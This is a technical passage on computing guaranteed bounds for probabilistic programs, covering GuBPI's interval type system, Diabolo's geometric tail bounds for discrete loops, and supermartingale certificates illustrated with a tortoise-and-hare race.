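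Sometimes no finite set of boxes can give a finite upper bound, even with exact arithmetic. Beutner and colleagues construct a program with a threshold that starts at 1. As long as each new draw is at most the threshold, the program halves the threshold and doubles the weight. Long runs are so rare that the normalising constant is only about 3.64. But any finite exhaustive set must contain a box that covers runs of infinitely many lengths. The weights in that box are unbounded, so the upper bound is infinite.

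GuBPI uses a type system to handle runs it has not followed. In most programming languages, a type records what kind of value an expression has, such as a number or text. Here it is a pair of intervals, one for the expression's value and one for the factor by which evaluating the expression multiplies the weight. A uniform draw has value [0, 1] and weight factor [1, 1]. Adding two expressions adds their values and multiplies their weight factors, and an observation multiplies the weight by the interval of its likelihood. The type of a recursive function gives, for an interval of inputs, an interval of results and an interval of weight factors. Checking such a type means assuming it for the recursive calls inside the function and verifying that the whole body then has it.

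GuBPI finds the types automatically by turning the program into a list of constraints on unknown intervals and enlarging the intervals until all the constraints hold. This process might never end. For example, if an interval must contain 0 and must also contain v + 1 whenever it contains v, it grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. GuBPI therefore applies widening, a standard technique in program analysis that replaces an upper end with ∞ as soon as it rises and a lower end with −∞ as soon as it falls. Here the result, [0, ∞], is the smallest interval possible. In other cases widening gives a larger interval than necessary. If the interval must contain 0 and must contain v/2 + 1 whenever it contains v, then [0, 2] satisfies the constraints, but widening again gives [0, ∞], which is still a valid bound.

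The pedestrian program from the first section shows how the types help. Beyond a depth that the user sets, GuBPI stops following the walk and replaces the rest of it with its type, which bounds the remaining distance by [0, ∞] and gives a weight factor of exactly 1, since the only observation comes after the walk. If the pedestrian has already walked 1.6 km by then, the total is at least 1.6 km, five standard deviations above the step counter's reading of 1.1 km. The weight is then at most 0.000015, compared with a peak of 3.99, so long walks add very little to the upper bound. If the pedestrian has walked only 0.5 km, the total could still be 1.1 km, so the upper bound has to use the peak weight. Neither walk adds anything to the lower bound, because the total has no upper limit.

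A single interval does not show how likely its values are. For the loop with the factor 1.5, the weight's interval must contain 1 and, for every value it contains, 1.5 times that value. It therefore has to be [1, ∞], and the upper bound is infinite although the true constant is 2. If the factor lies between 0 and 1, the interval [0, 1] works and the upper bound is finite.

The types also describe only runs that stop, and the query concerns only what those runs return. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends posterior inference to whole execution traces. With its proof certificates, one can ask how likely the program is to stay safe throughout its run, given the evidence.

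### Splitting sums instead of draws

Splitting every draw into intervals is wasteful if the weight depends only on a sum of draws, such as the total distance in the pedestrian program. A walk of eight steps has nine relevant draws apart from the choices of direction, and cutting each into 100 pieces would take 10¹⁸ boxes. Instead, GuBPI uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest possible total for each path, and divides the range between them into equal pieces. If the branch conditions are linear, the traces on the path whose total lies in a given piece form a polytope. GuBPI computes the polytope's volume with a program called Vinci and multiplies it by the least and greatest weights on the piece.

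In the running example with the coin of bias x, the weight is x, which ranges from 0.8 to 1 on the triangle x + y ≥ 1.8. Cutting this range at 0.9 divides the triangle into strips with areas 0.005 and 0.015. The lower bound on the mass is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.0175, and the upper bound is 0.9 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.015 = 0.0195. These two strips give a narrower interval than the 10,000 boxes in the table above.

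The weight need not be linear. The pedestrian's weight is a normal density applied to a linear total, and GuBPI bounds the density on each piece by interval arithmetic. If a draw comes from a non-uniform distribution, GuBPI also splits that draw into intervals and bounds its density on each one. It uses ordinary boxes for branch conditions that are not linear. When the weights are linear, their product can in principle be integrated exactly over the polytope, but Beutner and colleagues found this too slow for interesting programs.

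### GuBPI on programs with known answers

Beutner and colleagues ran GuBPI on 18 queries from VolComp's benchmarks. These programs have no observations, so they test only how well each tool bounds a plain probability. Four of the results were:

| Program | Query | VolComp | Time | GuBPI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tug-of-war | one pair's total is below another's | [0.6126, 0.6227] | 1.29 s | [0.6134, 0.6135] | 0.72 s |
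| herman-3 | count < 1 | [0.3750, 0.4091] | 0.47 s | [0.3749, 0.3751] | 124 s |
| ex-fig6 | c ≤ 5 | [0.4314, 2.0155] | 1.51 s | [0.7438, 0.7668] | 24.7 s |
| ex-cart | count ≥ 4 | [0.0000, 0.1150] | 0.15 s | [0.0000, 0.0001] | 67.4 s |

On tug-of-war, GuBPI was faster than VolComp and its interval was about a hundred times narrower. GuBPI was usually slower, however, sometimes by a factor of several hundred. In the last row, GuBPI's upper bound of 0.0001 shows that the event's probability is below a safety threshold of one in a thousand, but VolComp's bound of 0.115 does not. Neither bound is low enough for a threshold of one in a million.

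GuBPI failed on some of the other VolComp benchmarks. One of them, example-ckd-epi, has no loops and therefore finitely many paths, but GuBPI could not list them all in a reasonable time. VolComp handles such programs better because it selects a small number of likely paths. Beutner and colleagues suggest choosing paths in the same way and using the type system to bound the rest.

They also compared GuBPI with PSI, a solver that looks for an exact formula for the posterior. On twelve programs with finitely many possible results, the two tools gave the same results, and PSI was faster on every one. Beutner and colleagues recommend an exact solution whenever there is one. However, PSI does not support unbounded loops, and some examples in its own collection replace a loop with a fixed number of rounds. If the cutoff doesn't account for longer runs, the exact solution is for the shortened program,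 not the original. In one example, the cutoff produces a spike in the posterior at 10, the number of rounds allowed. GuBPI bounded the posterior of the original loop in 112 seconds, and its bounds have no such spike.

### The pedestrian program

The pedestrian program is the hardest of GuBPI's published tests. Its random walk ends with probability 1, but the expected number of steps is infinite. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute the bounds that ruled out Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples.

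In *Nonparametric Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Mak, Zaiser and Ong (2021) had earlier run Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a self-tuning variant of it on the same problem. Both results were far from those of ten million importance samples. But that reference was itself an estimate, and its weights were so uneven that the ten million samples were equivalent to only about 440,000 equally weighted ones. The comparison was strong evidence that Pyro was wrong, which GuBPI's bounds later proved.

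Pyro ran a slightly different program, but the difference cannot explain the discrepancy. To keep the running time finite, Beutner and colleagues made the walk stop once the pedestrian had covered more than 10 km, and a walk that long has a weight below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle that slides over a surface with one dimension for each draw. If moving the particle changes how many steps the pedestrian takes, the number of dimensions changes during the simulation. Mak and colleagues designed a version that adds dimensions as needed, and they proved that it converges to the posterior under suitable conditions. *LazyHMC* (Crăciun, 2026) proposes another version for programs with infinitely many dimensions and calls general-purpose inference for such models "notoriously difficult".

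The usual way to check a sampler is simulation-based calibration. It draws a parameter at random from the prior, generates artificial data from it, runs the sampler on these data and records where the original parameter ranks among the samples. Over many repetitions, a correct sampler makes every rank equally likely. Beutner and colleagues compared the cost of this test with that of GuBPI on three problems where Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives wrong answers:

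| Program | GuBPI | Simulation-based calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two normal distributions, one dimension | 39 seconds | 1 hour |
| The same mixture, two dimensions | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Pedestrian | 1.5 hours | more than 300 hours (projected) |

For the pedestrian program, 32 hours of calibration was inconclusive. Beutner and colleagues could use only 332 of the 630 simulations because the sampler had rejected nearly all its moves in the rest. The samples within each run were also so similar that the ranks were unreliable. Keeping only every tenth sample would have reduced this problem but taken at least ten times as long. Beutner and colleagues did not run that test, so the figure of 300 hours is an estimate.

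On the mixture, GuBPI and calibration both detected that the sampler finds one of the posterior's peaks and misses the others. Going from one dimension to two multiplied GuBPI's time by about 370 but increased calibration's time by only half. In still higher dimensions, calibration was clearly the better choice. However, its results are statistical, and a fixed number of simulations can miss an error confined to a very unlikely region, which is a serious weakness if that region is the harmful one.

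### Replacing the boxes with polynomials

Wang and colleagues computed bounds for the pedestrian program without following its paths. They divided the possible starting points, from 0 to 3 km, into 30 pieces of 0.1 km. For each piece, they looked for a polynomial whose average value does not increase from one step to the next. Its variables are the current position and the distance walked so far. This polynomial is the guess in the guess-and-check method for upper bounds from the first section. Reversing the inequality gives lower bounds for this program, whose walk ends with probability 1 and whose weight is bounded.

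A polynomial fits well only over a limited range, so they stopped the program once the position or the distance exceeded 5 km. Someone 5 km from home must still walk 5 km back, so in either case the final distance is at least 5 km. The weight of a stopped run is therefore at most 2.1 × 10⁻³³⁰, and the upper bound includes this number for those runs.

The resulting bounds were comparable to GuBPI's and took two-thirds as long to compute. On other programs with a single observation at the end, the method was up to 15 times faster. It also handles some loops that multiply the weight by more than 1 in each round, for which GuBPI's single interval is infinite. In a simplified model of how the number of species grows, each birth multiplies the weight by 1.1, and the bounds agreed with a simulation of a million runs. Such loops must meet extra conditions, since their normalising constants may be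 infinite. The numerical solvers that find the polynomials can also make rounding errors that invalidate a bound, so the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory.

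## Bounding discrete programs with unbounded loops

GuBPI's intervals and Wang and colleagues' polynomials bound the probability that a result lies in a given range, but neither gives an upper bound on the mean of a result that can be arbitrarily large. Zaiser and colleagues' method can often bound both that mean and how quickly probability falls as results get larger, but it works only for discrete programs.

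Every variable in their language is a non-negative whole number. A program can add a constant to a variable, subtract one (stopping at zero), compare a variable with a constant, flip a coin of fixed bias, branch, loop, and discard a run by hard conditioning. The language has no continuous draws, multiplication or comparisons between two variables. It is still Turing-complete, so a program can implement the missing whole-number arithmetic with loops, but this makes it harder to analyse.

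### Following a loop for a few rounds

The paper's running example is a puzzle by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel. Someone throws a fair die until it shows a 6, and every throw turns out to be even. How many throws should we expect, counting the 6?

```
throws = 0
die = 0
while die != 6:
    die = uniform{1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}
    observe die in {2, 4, 6}
    throws = throws + 1
```

The correct answer is 1.5, which only 27% of participants chose in a survey on Gil Kalai's mathematics blog. Replacing the die with one that has only the faces 2, 4 and 6 gives 3, which is too high because long sequences rarely stay even throughout, so the evidence favours short ones.

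In each round, the program discards the run with probability 1/2, stops at a 6 with probability 1/6, and goes on with probability 1/3. Zaiser and colleagues unroll the loop three times, which in their count covers two throws and the test before a third. The runs they have followed to the end have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| An odd throw, run discarded | 2/3 | 7/9 |
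| A 6 on the first throw | 1/6 | 5/18 |
| A 6 on the second throw | 1/18 | 1/6 |
| A 6 on the nth throw, for any one n above 2 | 0 | 1/9 |

The lower bounds add up to 8/9. The residual mass is the remaining 1/9, the probability that the first two throws are each 2 or 4. Each upper bound is the lower bound plus 1/9, by the b + c rule with the residual mass as c. The rule gives valid upper bounds here because hard conditioning never increases a run's weight. The unnormalised mass of "one throw" therefore lies in [1/6, 5/18].

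The calculation also avoids listing every path, because it stores one probability for each combination of variable values and merges paths that lead to the same values. For example, a program that counts the heads in thirty coin flips has about a billion paths but only 31 possible counts. The table of combinations can still become very large if the program has many variables.

For "one throw", the upper bound is needlessly high. A run still going after two throws can't end with a count of one, so the mass is exactly 1/6. Zaiser and colleagues' tool, Diabolo, can correct this by computing an interval of values that each variable may still take in the unfinished runs.

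If the program terminates almost surely, the residual mass shrinks to zero as the unrolling continues, and the bounds converge to the true probabilities. Convergence is slower when the loop is more likely to continue. The failing machine from the first section continues with probability 0.48, so 19 rounds bring its residual mass below one in a million. A loop that continues with probability 0.999 needs 13,809 rounds. If the program has a positive probability of running forever, the residual mass never falls below that probability.

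The residual mass gives no upper bound on the mean number of throws, however far the loop is unrolled. If the unfinished 1/9 of the runs all took a million throws, they would add about 111,000 to the unnormalised mean, and nothing in the calculation rules out a million throws or even a billion. Tail bounds have the same problem. The upper bound on the mass of runs with more than n throws is 1/9 for both n = 10 and n = 10,000,000, while the true mass falls by a factor of three with each extra throw. More unrolling replaces 1/9 with a smaller constant, but the bound still doesn't fall as n grows.

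Some programs have no finite mean, so no method can always supply one. For example, suppose a variable starts at 1 and doubles each time a fair coin lands heads, until the first tails. It ends at 2ᵐ with probability 1/2ᵐ⁺¹, where m is the number of heads. Each possible m therefore contributes 1/2 to the mean, which is infinite.

### A bound that shrinks with every round

Bounding the mean requires some information about the unfinished runs. Zaiser and colleagues look for a measure that shrinks by a fixed factor in every round. A measure here assigns a nonnegative mass to each program state, and the masses need not add up to 1.

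Let μ be the measure of states at the start of a loop. Split it into μ_exit, the part that leaves the loop at once, and μ_stay, the part that goes through the body. Write B(μ_stay) for the measure after one pass through the body, and suppose that for some c below 1,

$$B(\mu_{\text{stay}}) \;\le\; c\,\mu \quad \text{at every state.}$$

The part that leaves after one round is then at most c · μ_exit. Doubling the mass that enters the body doubles the mass that comes out, and adding mass never reduces the output. The same inequality therefore applies again in the next round, and the part that leaves after two rounds is at most c² · μ_exit. Adding up all the rounds gives

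$$\text{output of the loop} \;\le\; (1 + c + c^2 + \cdots)\,\mu_{\text{exit}} \;=\; \frac{\mu_{\text{exit}}}{1-c}.$$

The starting distribution itself hardly ever satisfies the condition. A counter shows why:

```
x = 0
while flip(1/2):
    x = x + 1
```

At the start, x = 0 has mass 1 and every other value has mass 0. After one round, x = 1 has mass 1/2, which is larger than any multiple of its initial mass of 0, so μ fails the condition. We can replace μ with a larger measure ν that satisfies it. Since extra mass at the start can only increase the output, ν_exit/(1 − c) is still an upper bound. Zaiser and colleagues call ν a contraction invariant.

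For the counter, try ν(n) = αⁿ with α below 1. This gives x = 0 a mass of 1, so ν lies above the starting distribution. One round keeps half of the mass and moves it up by one, which leaves αⁿ⁻¹/2 at each n from 1 upwards. This is at most cαⁿ exactly when cα ≥ 1/2. The smallest c that works is 1/(2α), so α must exceed 1/2. The other half of ν leaves the loop, and the bound is

$$P(x = n) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha^n}{2(1-c)} \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha-1}\,\alpha^n .$$

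Multiplying the upper bound on the probability of each outcome n by n, then summing, bounds the mean above by α²/((2α − 1)(1 − α)²). This is smallest at α ≈ 0.618, where it is 11.09, while the true mean is 1. The bound on the mean is so loose because the upper bounds on the probabilities add up to 6.85 instead of 1.

The best α depends on the query. An α close to 1/2 almost matches the true rate at which the probabilities fall, but the factor in front becomes large:

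| n | True probability | Bound with α = 0.618 | Bound with α = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Unrolling the loop first makes the bound on the mean much tighter. After u rounds, the unfinished runs have total mass 2⁻ᵘ, all at x = u. The measure cᵘαⁿ bounds this mass from above because cα = 1/2, so the unfinished runs add at most cᵘ × 11.09 to the mean. With α = 0.618, c is 0.809, and after thirty rounds this is 0.019. The exact part contributes at most 1, so the mean is at most 1.019. Diabolo's optimiser gets a slightly tighter bound of 1.006 with thirty rounds, and 1.000037 with fifty.

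### From invariants to polynomial inequalities

The guess αⁿ was enough for the counter, but other programs need more flexible shapes. Even adding 1 to a variable with a geometric distribution produces something that isn't geometric, because the value 0 now has mass 0. Zaiser and colleagues therefore use eventually geometric distributions (EGDs), which may take any values at first and then fall by a constant factor:

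$$p(i) = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{for } i < d \\ p_d\,\alpha^{\,i-d} & \text{for } i \ge d \end{cases}$$

For several variables, the free values form a block, and each variable has its own decay rate. With two variables and a 2 by 2 block, the mass at (3, 4) is the block's corner entry p₁₁ times α₁²α₂³, since the point lies two steps beyond the block in the first variable and three in the second.

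This shape keeps the calculation finite. To show that one EGD lies below another, it is enough to extend both blocks to the same size and compare their entries and decay rates. Adding a constant shifts the block, and a condition such as x = 2 sets some entries to zero. Branches are harder because the sum of two geometric tails with different rates isn't geometric. The analysis bounds the sum with a geometric tail whose rate is at least as large as both, which loses some precision.

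Once the user fixes the size of the blocks, the unknowns in an invariant are the block entries, the decay rates and c. The requirements that ν covers the starting distribution and shrinks by the factor c become polynomial inequalities in these unknowns.

A random walk gives an instructive one. The walk starts at position 1, moves right with probability r and left with probability 1 − r, and stops at 0. A second variable counts the steps. Away from the edges, suppose ν is proportional to α₁ to the power of the position times α₂ to the power of the step count. Mass arrives at a position from its left neighbour with probability r and from its right neighbour with probability 1 − r, so the shrinking condition is

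$$\frac{r}{\alpha_1} + (1-r)\,\alpha_1 \;\le\; c\,\alpha_2 .$$

If r is below 1/2, the left side is smallest at α₁ = √(r/(1 − r)), where it equals 2√(r(1 − r)). For r = 1/4 this is 0.866, so α₂ can be any number between 0.866 and 1, with a suitable c. The true probability of taking n steps falls like 0.866ⁿ/n^1.5, so the method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible geometric rate. If r is 1/2 or more, the left side is at least 1 for every α₁ below 1, so the inequality has no solution.

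Algorithms can decide whether any such system has a solution, but the general problem is NP-hard. The exact solver Z3 could handle only the simplest cases. Diabolo instead uses a numerical optimiser, IPOPT, and then checks the solution in exact arithmetic. To limit the extra computation from unrolling, it first finds the decay rates and c without unrolling. The inequalities for the unrolled program are then linear in the remaining unknowns, so linear programming can solve them quickly.

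### Diabolo's results

Zaiser and colleagues tested Diabolo on 43 programs with loops, 29 from the collections of three other tools and 14 they wrote themselves. Diabolo found a geometric bound for 37 of them, each within three seconds when it did no unrolling. The language can express all 43 programs, but Zaiser and colleagues had excluded more than two dozen others, mostly because those needed continuous draws, negative numbers or comparisons between variables.

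For five programs, Z3 proved that the inequalities have no solution with invariant sizes from 1 to 4. Three have an infinite expected running time, which rules out a solution at any size. Zaiser and colleagues suspect that the other two have no geometric bound either. The sixth failure was a five-process version of Herman's protocol, in which a ring of computers recovers from errors by flipping coins. Its inequalities were too complex to solve in five minutes.

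They then measured how tight the bounds are, running Diabolo once to optimise the mean and once to optimise the decay rate:

| Program | Rounds unrolled for the mean | True mean | Bounds on the mean | True decay rate | Bound on the decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die puzzle | 40 | 1.5 | [1.499, 1.501] | 0.3333 | 0.3395 |
| Coin-flip counter | 30 | 1 | [0.9999, 1.006] | 0.5 | 0.5037 |
| Collecting five coupons | 80 | 11.42 | [11.41, 11.56] | 0.8 | 0.8002 |
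| Random walk, r = 1/4 | 70 | 2 | [1.999, 2.542] | 0.8660 | 0.8682 |
| Las Vegas search | 200 | 20 | [19.98, 26.79] | 0.9523 | 0.9524 |
| Two-dimensional walk | 70 | unknown | [7.394, 100.4] | unknown | 0.9385 |
| Three-dimensional walk | 30 | unknown | [9.443, 6.85 × 10⁵] | unknown | 0.9812 |

Diabolo's bound is close to the true decay rate where that rate is known. The bounds on the mean are tight when the tail decays quickly but become poor as the decay slows. For the three-dimensional walk, the upper bound is more than 70,000 times the lower one. Unrolling helps little there because thirty factors of 0.9812 still multiply to 0.57, compared with about 10⁻⁹ for thirty factors of 0.5037. In theory the bounds keep improving with more rounds, but this run already took 290 of the 300 seconds allowed.

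Zaiser and colleagues used GuBPI and Diabolo to compute the same bounds for three programs, and Diabolo's residual-mass method was about 120 to 200,000 times faster. GuBPI took 0.7 seconds on the counter, 90 seconds on the random walk and 156 seconds on the die puzzle, while Diabolo took 0.006, 0.002 and 0.0008 seconds. Much of the difference comes from GuBPI's support for continuous draws and soft conditioning, which these programs don't use.

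The residual-mass bounds are also tighter than the geometric ones for probabilities of small values, such as the probability of exactly three throws. An analyst needs a geometric bound only for means, higher moments and probabilities of large values.

Polar, a tool that computes moments of loops exactly, is the closest competitor on means. For the five-coupon problem, Polar found the exact mean, 137/12, in 75 seconds, while Diabolo took 48 seconds to compute an interval containing it. Polar timed out on the Las Vegas search, and it can't handle the die puzzle because it doesn't support conditioning.

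### When a geometric bound exists

A geometric bound can exist only if the tails of the program's output and running time both fall at least geometrically, so all moments of the running time must be finite. This excludes the symmetric random walk (r = 1/2), which reaches 0 with probability 1 but has an infinite expected number of steps. A version of the pedestrian program with whole-number steps would also be excluded if its expected number of steps were infinite.

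Zaiser and colleagues also prove that a bound always exists for loops that meet three requirements. The body may only add or subtract constants, flip coins, branch on the results and discard runs. The loop's condition must ensure that no subtraction is cut off at zero. Some weighted sum of the variables, with nonnegative weights, must decrease on average in every round. The random walk with r below 1/2 qualifies, since its position falls by 1 − 2r per step on average.

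Outside this class, the search can fail even if the true distribution is very simple. Consider a program with two loops:

```
x = 0
y = 0
while flip(1/2):
    x = x + 1
    y = y + 1
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    x = x - 1
    y = y - 1
```

The two variables are always equal, so both end at 0. But beyond its block, an EGD is a product of separate powers for x and y, which can't express that x equals y. The invariant must therefore assign mass to states where one variable is large and the other small, and the second loop leaves some of that mass above 0. Diabolo bounds the final mean by 0.0071 and the decay rate by 0.5001, although the true value of both is 0.

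The error is small here, but it can make a longer analysis fail. Suppose the program ends with a test that loops forever if x is not 0. No real run enters that loop, but the analysis sends some spurious mass into it, and no contraction invariant exists for a loop that never ends. The search then finds no bound, although the output is still (0, 0) with probability 1.

### Work since 2025

Haase, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures*, relax the requirement that the measure shrinks. They bound the expected number of times that a run visits each state at the start of a round. If g is the starting distribution, a measure I is an upper bound on these visits whenever

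$$g + B(I_{\text{stay}}) \;\le\; I .$$

A run leaves the loop only once, so I_exit is an upper bound on the loop's output. If ν is a contraction invariant, then ν/(1 − c) is such a measure, because ν + cν/(1 − c) = ν/(1 − c).

The converse is false, and the weaker condition gives a tighter bound for the coin-flip counter. The measure I(n) = 2⁻ⁿ satisfies this condition with equality, and half of I leaves the loop, so P(x = n) ≤ 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which is the exact distribution. A contraction invariant can't prove this bound because α must be strictly above 1/2. Haase and colleagues also show that the upper bound equals the true output if I has finite total mass and I_exit has the same total mass as g. In this example, I_exit and g both have total mass 1.

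Their tool writes I as a ratio of two polynomials. For the counter this is 2/(2 − X), whose expansion in powers of X has the coefficients 2⁻ⁿ. The tool tries ratios of increasing degree, solves for the unknown coefficients and checks that the expansion has no negative terms. It solved most of the small test loops in less than a second, though some needed a template from the user. It failed on a loop that may run forever, where the expected number of visits is infinite, and on a pair of consecutive loops, where it couldn't verify that all the terms were nonnegative. It doesn't yet support conditioning, so it can't handle the die puzzle.

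*The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (Zhou, Wang and Reps, 2026) also combines exact probabilities for small values with a simple tail, but this tail need not lie above the true one. Its tool, DICKENS, analyses quantities such as completion times for processes made of independent parts that run in sequence, run in parallel, race each other or restart after a failure. When it analyses the mean, it chooses a geometric tail that preserves the mean of the distribution being simplified, and it separately bounds the errors from combining these approximations.

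One example is a quantum repeater, a device that links distant points by joining shorter links. When a join fails, the repeater must redo the work below it. With four links and only four exact probabilities stored at each stage, DICKENS gives a mean completion time of 15.0939, with a proven error of at most 0.0091. For chains of up to 4,096 links whose joins usually succeed, it bounds the mean to within 1%, while the exact method runs out of memory at 16 links. DICKENS handles a much narrower class of programs than Diabolo, which also allows conditioning, general loops and variables that depend on each other.

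Diabolo's bounds hold only for fixed starting values, so a new input requires a new analysis. *Polynomial Invariants for Probabilistic Transition Systems with Unbounded Support* (2026) extends Polar to produce formulas that bound the moments of a loop's variables when the loop stops. In many of the examples, the upper and lower formulas have the same leading term. The formulas are valid only if certain moments of the running time are finite. Existing methods couldn't establish this for one of the two example loops, so it had to be proved separately by hand.

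## Proving that a loop rarely fails: supermartingale certificates

Diabolo follows probability forward from one fixed starting state. An analysis that only has to bound the probability of failure can work backwards instead, looking for a function that overestimates this probability from every state at once. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs*, introduce their version of the method with a race between a tortoise and a hare:

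```
x = 40
y = 0
while x <= 99 and y <= 99:
    x = x + 1
    if flip(1/2):
        y = y + 2
assert x >= 100
```

The tortoise, at position x, starts 40 units ahead and moves one unit per round. The hare, at y, either jumps two units or rests. The finish line is at 100, and the assertion fails if the hare gets there first.

To win, the hare must make 50 jumps in at most 59 rounds. The exact probability equals that of getting at least 50 heads in 59 coin flips, which is 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. Listing paths is a poor way to compute it, because no run ends before round 50, when there are already 2⁵⁰ paths. Zaiser and colleagues merge paths that reach the same positions, which leaves only about 1,800 pairs of positions. But the number of pairs grows with the length of the race, and a loop with no limit on its iterations may have infinitely many states.

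### The three conditions

A certificate is a function f of the program's state that meets three conditions:

1. f is never negative.
2. f is at least 1 in every state that violates the assertion.
3. If the loop runs another round, the expected value of f after that round is no larger than its value before.

The value of f in the starting state is then an upper bound on the probability that the assertion ever fails. The conditions must hold in every state the program can reach, however unlikely. Since the exact set of reachable states is often unknown, an analyst may check the conditions on any larger set that contains it.

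We can picture f as the fortune of a gambler who bets on the hare at odds that are never favourable. The gambler never goes into debt and holds at least £1 whenever the hare wins. Nobody can expect to gain money at such odds, so the gambler must have started with at least £1 times the probability that the hare wins.

The constant function f = 1 meets all three conditions for every program, but it proves only that a probability is at most 1. The hard part is finding an f that is small at the start.

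### Two proofs that a certificate is sound

The first proof uses the loop equation from the first section. For any function g of the state, let Φ(g) be the right-hand side of that equation with g in place of V, the true failure probability. Φ(g) is 1 in a state that violates the assertion, 0 where the loop has ended safely, and otherwise the average of g one round later. The three conditions imply that Φ(f) ≤ f in every state. Since 0 ≤ f, and a larger g never gives a smaller Φ(g), we have Φ(0) ≤ Φ(f) ≤ f. Applying Φ again gives Φ(Φ(0)) ≤ f, and so on. As in the first section, the sequence 0, Φ(0), Φ(Φ(0)), ... rises towards V, the least fixed point of Φ, so V ≤ f. This argument is known as Park induction. The bound of 0.04 for the failing machine in the first section was a certificate of this kind, for a loop with only one running state.

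The second proof follows a single random run. Let Mₙ be the value of f after n rounds, held constant once the loop has ended. By the third condition Mₙ is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, so its expected value never rises above f(start). If the assertion has failed within n rounds, Mₙ is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. Hence

$$P(\text{failure within } n \text{ rounds}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[M_n] \;\le\; f(\text{start}).$$

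The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so it also bounds the probability of failure at any time.

Both proofs hold even if the loop doesn't terminate. A run that goes on forever never violates the final assertion, so it can't make an upper bound wrong, though it can make a lower bound wrong.

Certificates also exist for richer requirements on infinite runs, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cover this wider class.

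### The best exponential certificate for the race

Wang, Sun and colleagues look for certificates of the form f(x, y) = exp(ax + by + c), because the probability of failure often shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each unit of safety margin. In the race, one round multiplies f by e^(a+2b) if the hare jumps and by e^a if it rests. The third condition therefore becomes

$$\tfrac12\, e^{a}\,\bigl(e^{2b} + 1\bigr) \;\le\; 1 .$$

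The positions x and y cancel, so this inequality covers every state. For the second condition, a should be negative and b positive, since the tortoise's progress hurts the hare and the hare's own progress helps it. Among the violations, f is then smallest when the hare wins at the last moment, with x = 99 and y = 100, so the condition requires 99a + 100b + c ≥ 0.

The best certificate makes both inequalities equalities. Solving them for a and c leaves

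$$f(40, 0) = e^{-100b}\left(\frac{1 + e^{2b}}{2}\right)^{59} .$$

For each positive b, this is a Chernoff bound, a standard concentration inequality, on the probability of at least 50 heads in 59 flips. The best exponential certificate therefore gives exactly the best Chernoff bound. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(2b) = 50/9, and so

$$a = -\ln\tfrac{59}{18} \approx -1.187, \qquad b = \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{50}{9} \approx 0.857, \qquad c \approx 31.79, \qquad f(40,0) \approx 1.52 \times 10^{-7}.$$

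With these values, a jump multiplies f by 100/59 and a rest multiplies it by 18/59. The two factors average 1. Fifty jumps and nine rests turn the initial 1.52 × 10⁻⁷ into exactly 1.

The bound is 5.8 times the true probability because f is larger than it needs to be at the end of the race. For example, f reaches about 44,000 if the hare wins without resting, where 1 would be enough, and is 0.055 if the tortoise wins with the hare at 98, where 0 would be enough. The bound is still low enough to show that the true probability is at most one in a million.

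Anyone who receives a certificate can repeat the check, and doing so here reveals a misprint. The paper's 2020 text gives b ≈ 4.26, which would make the expected value of f grow more than 700-fold in each round. An appendix instead gives exp(−1.18x + 0.85y + 31.79), which agrees with the derivation up to rounding. This function is still not quite a certificate, because its value at x = 99, y = 100 is 0.97, below the required 1. Raising the constant to 31.82 fixes this, and the bound becomes 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

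The same f bounds the hare's chances from other starting positions. If the tortoise starts at 35, the certificate above gives a bound of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ without any new analysis, though optimising a, b and c for that start improves it to 2.16 × 10⁻⁵. A longer race doesn't make the search harder, because there are still only three unknowns. If the tortoise starts at 400 and the finish line is at 1,000, the best bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴.

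### How a computer finds the numbers

Calculus was enough to find a certificate for the race, but larger programs have more variables and several loops. For these programs, Wang, Sun and colleagues give two algorithms for finding exponential certificates.

The first looks for the exponent before the certificate. It searches for a linear function η of the state that is at most 0 at the start and at least 0 at every violation. On average, η must fall by at least ε in each step, and all its possible changes must lie in an interval of width Δ. Hoeffding's lemma states that for a random change X in such an interval and any t ≥ 0,

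$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{tX}\bigr] \;\le\; \exp\Bigl(t\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{t^2\Delta^2}{8}\Bigr) \;\le\; \exp\Bigl(-t\varepsilon + \frac{t^2\Delta^2}{8}\Bigr).$$

When t = 8ε/Δ², the right-hand side is 1, so exp(8εη/Δ²) doesn't rise on average and is a certificate. For a fixed ε, finding η is a linear programming problem, and the algorithm solves it for different values of ε to find the best one. This takes polynomial time. The method extends to exponents that are polynomials in the program's variables.

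The second algorithm works with the exponential inequalities directly. In general, the variables do not cancel as they did in the race, so each inequality must hold at every point of a region such as "x ≤ 99 and y ≤ 99". Such a region is the sum of a polytope and a cone of directions in which the region extends forever. Because the exponential function is convex, it is enough to check the inequality at the polytope's corners, provided no term of the inequality grows along the cone. For the region in the race, the polytope is the single point (99, 99), and the cone contains the directions in which neither x nor y increases. This leaves finitely many convex constraints on the unknown coefficients, and standard solvers can approximate the best solution to any accuracy.

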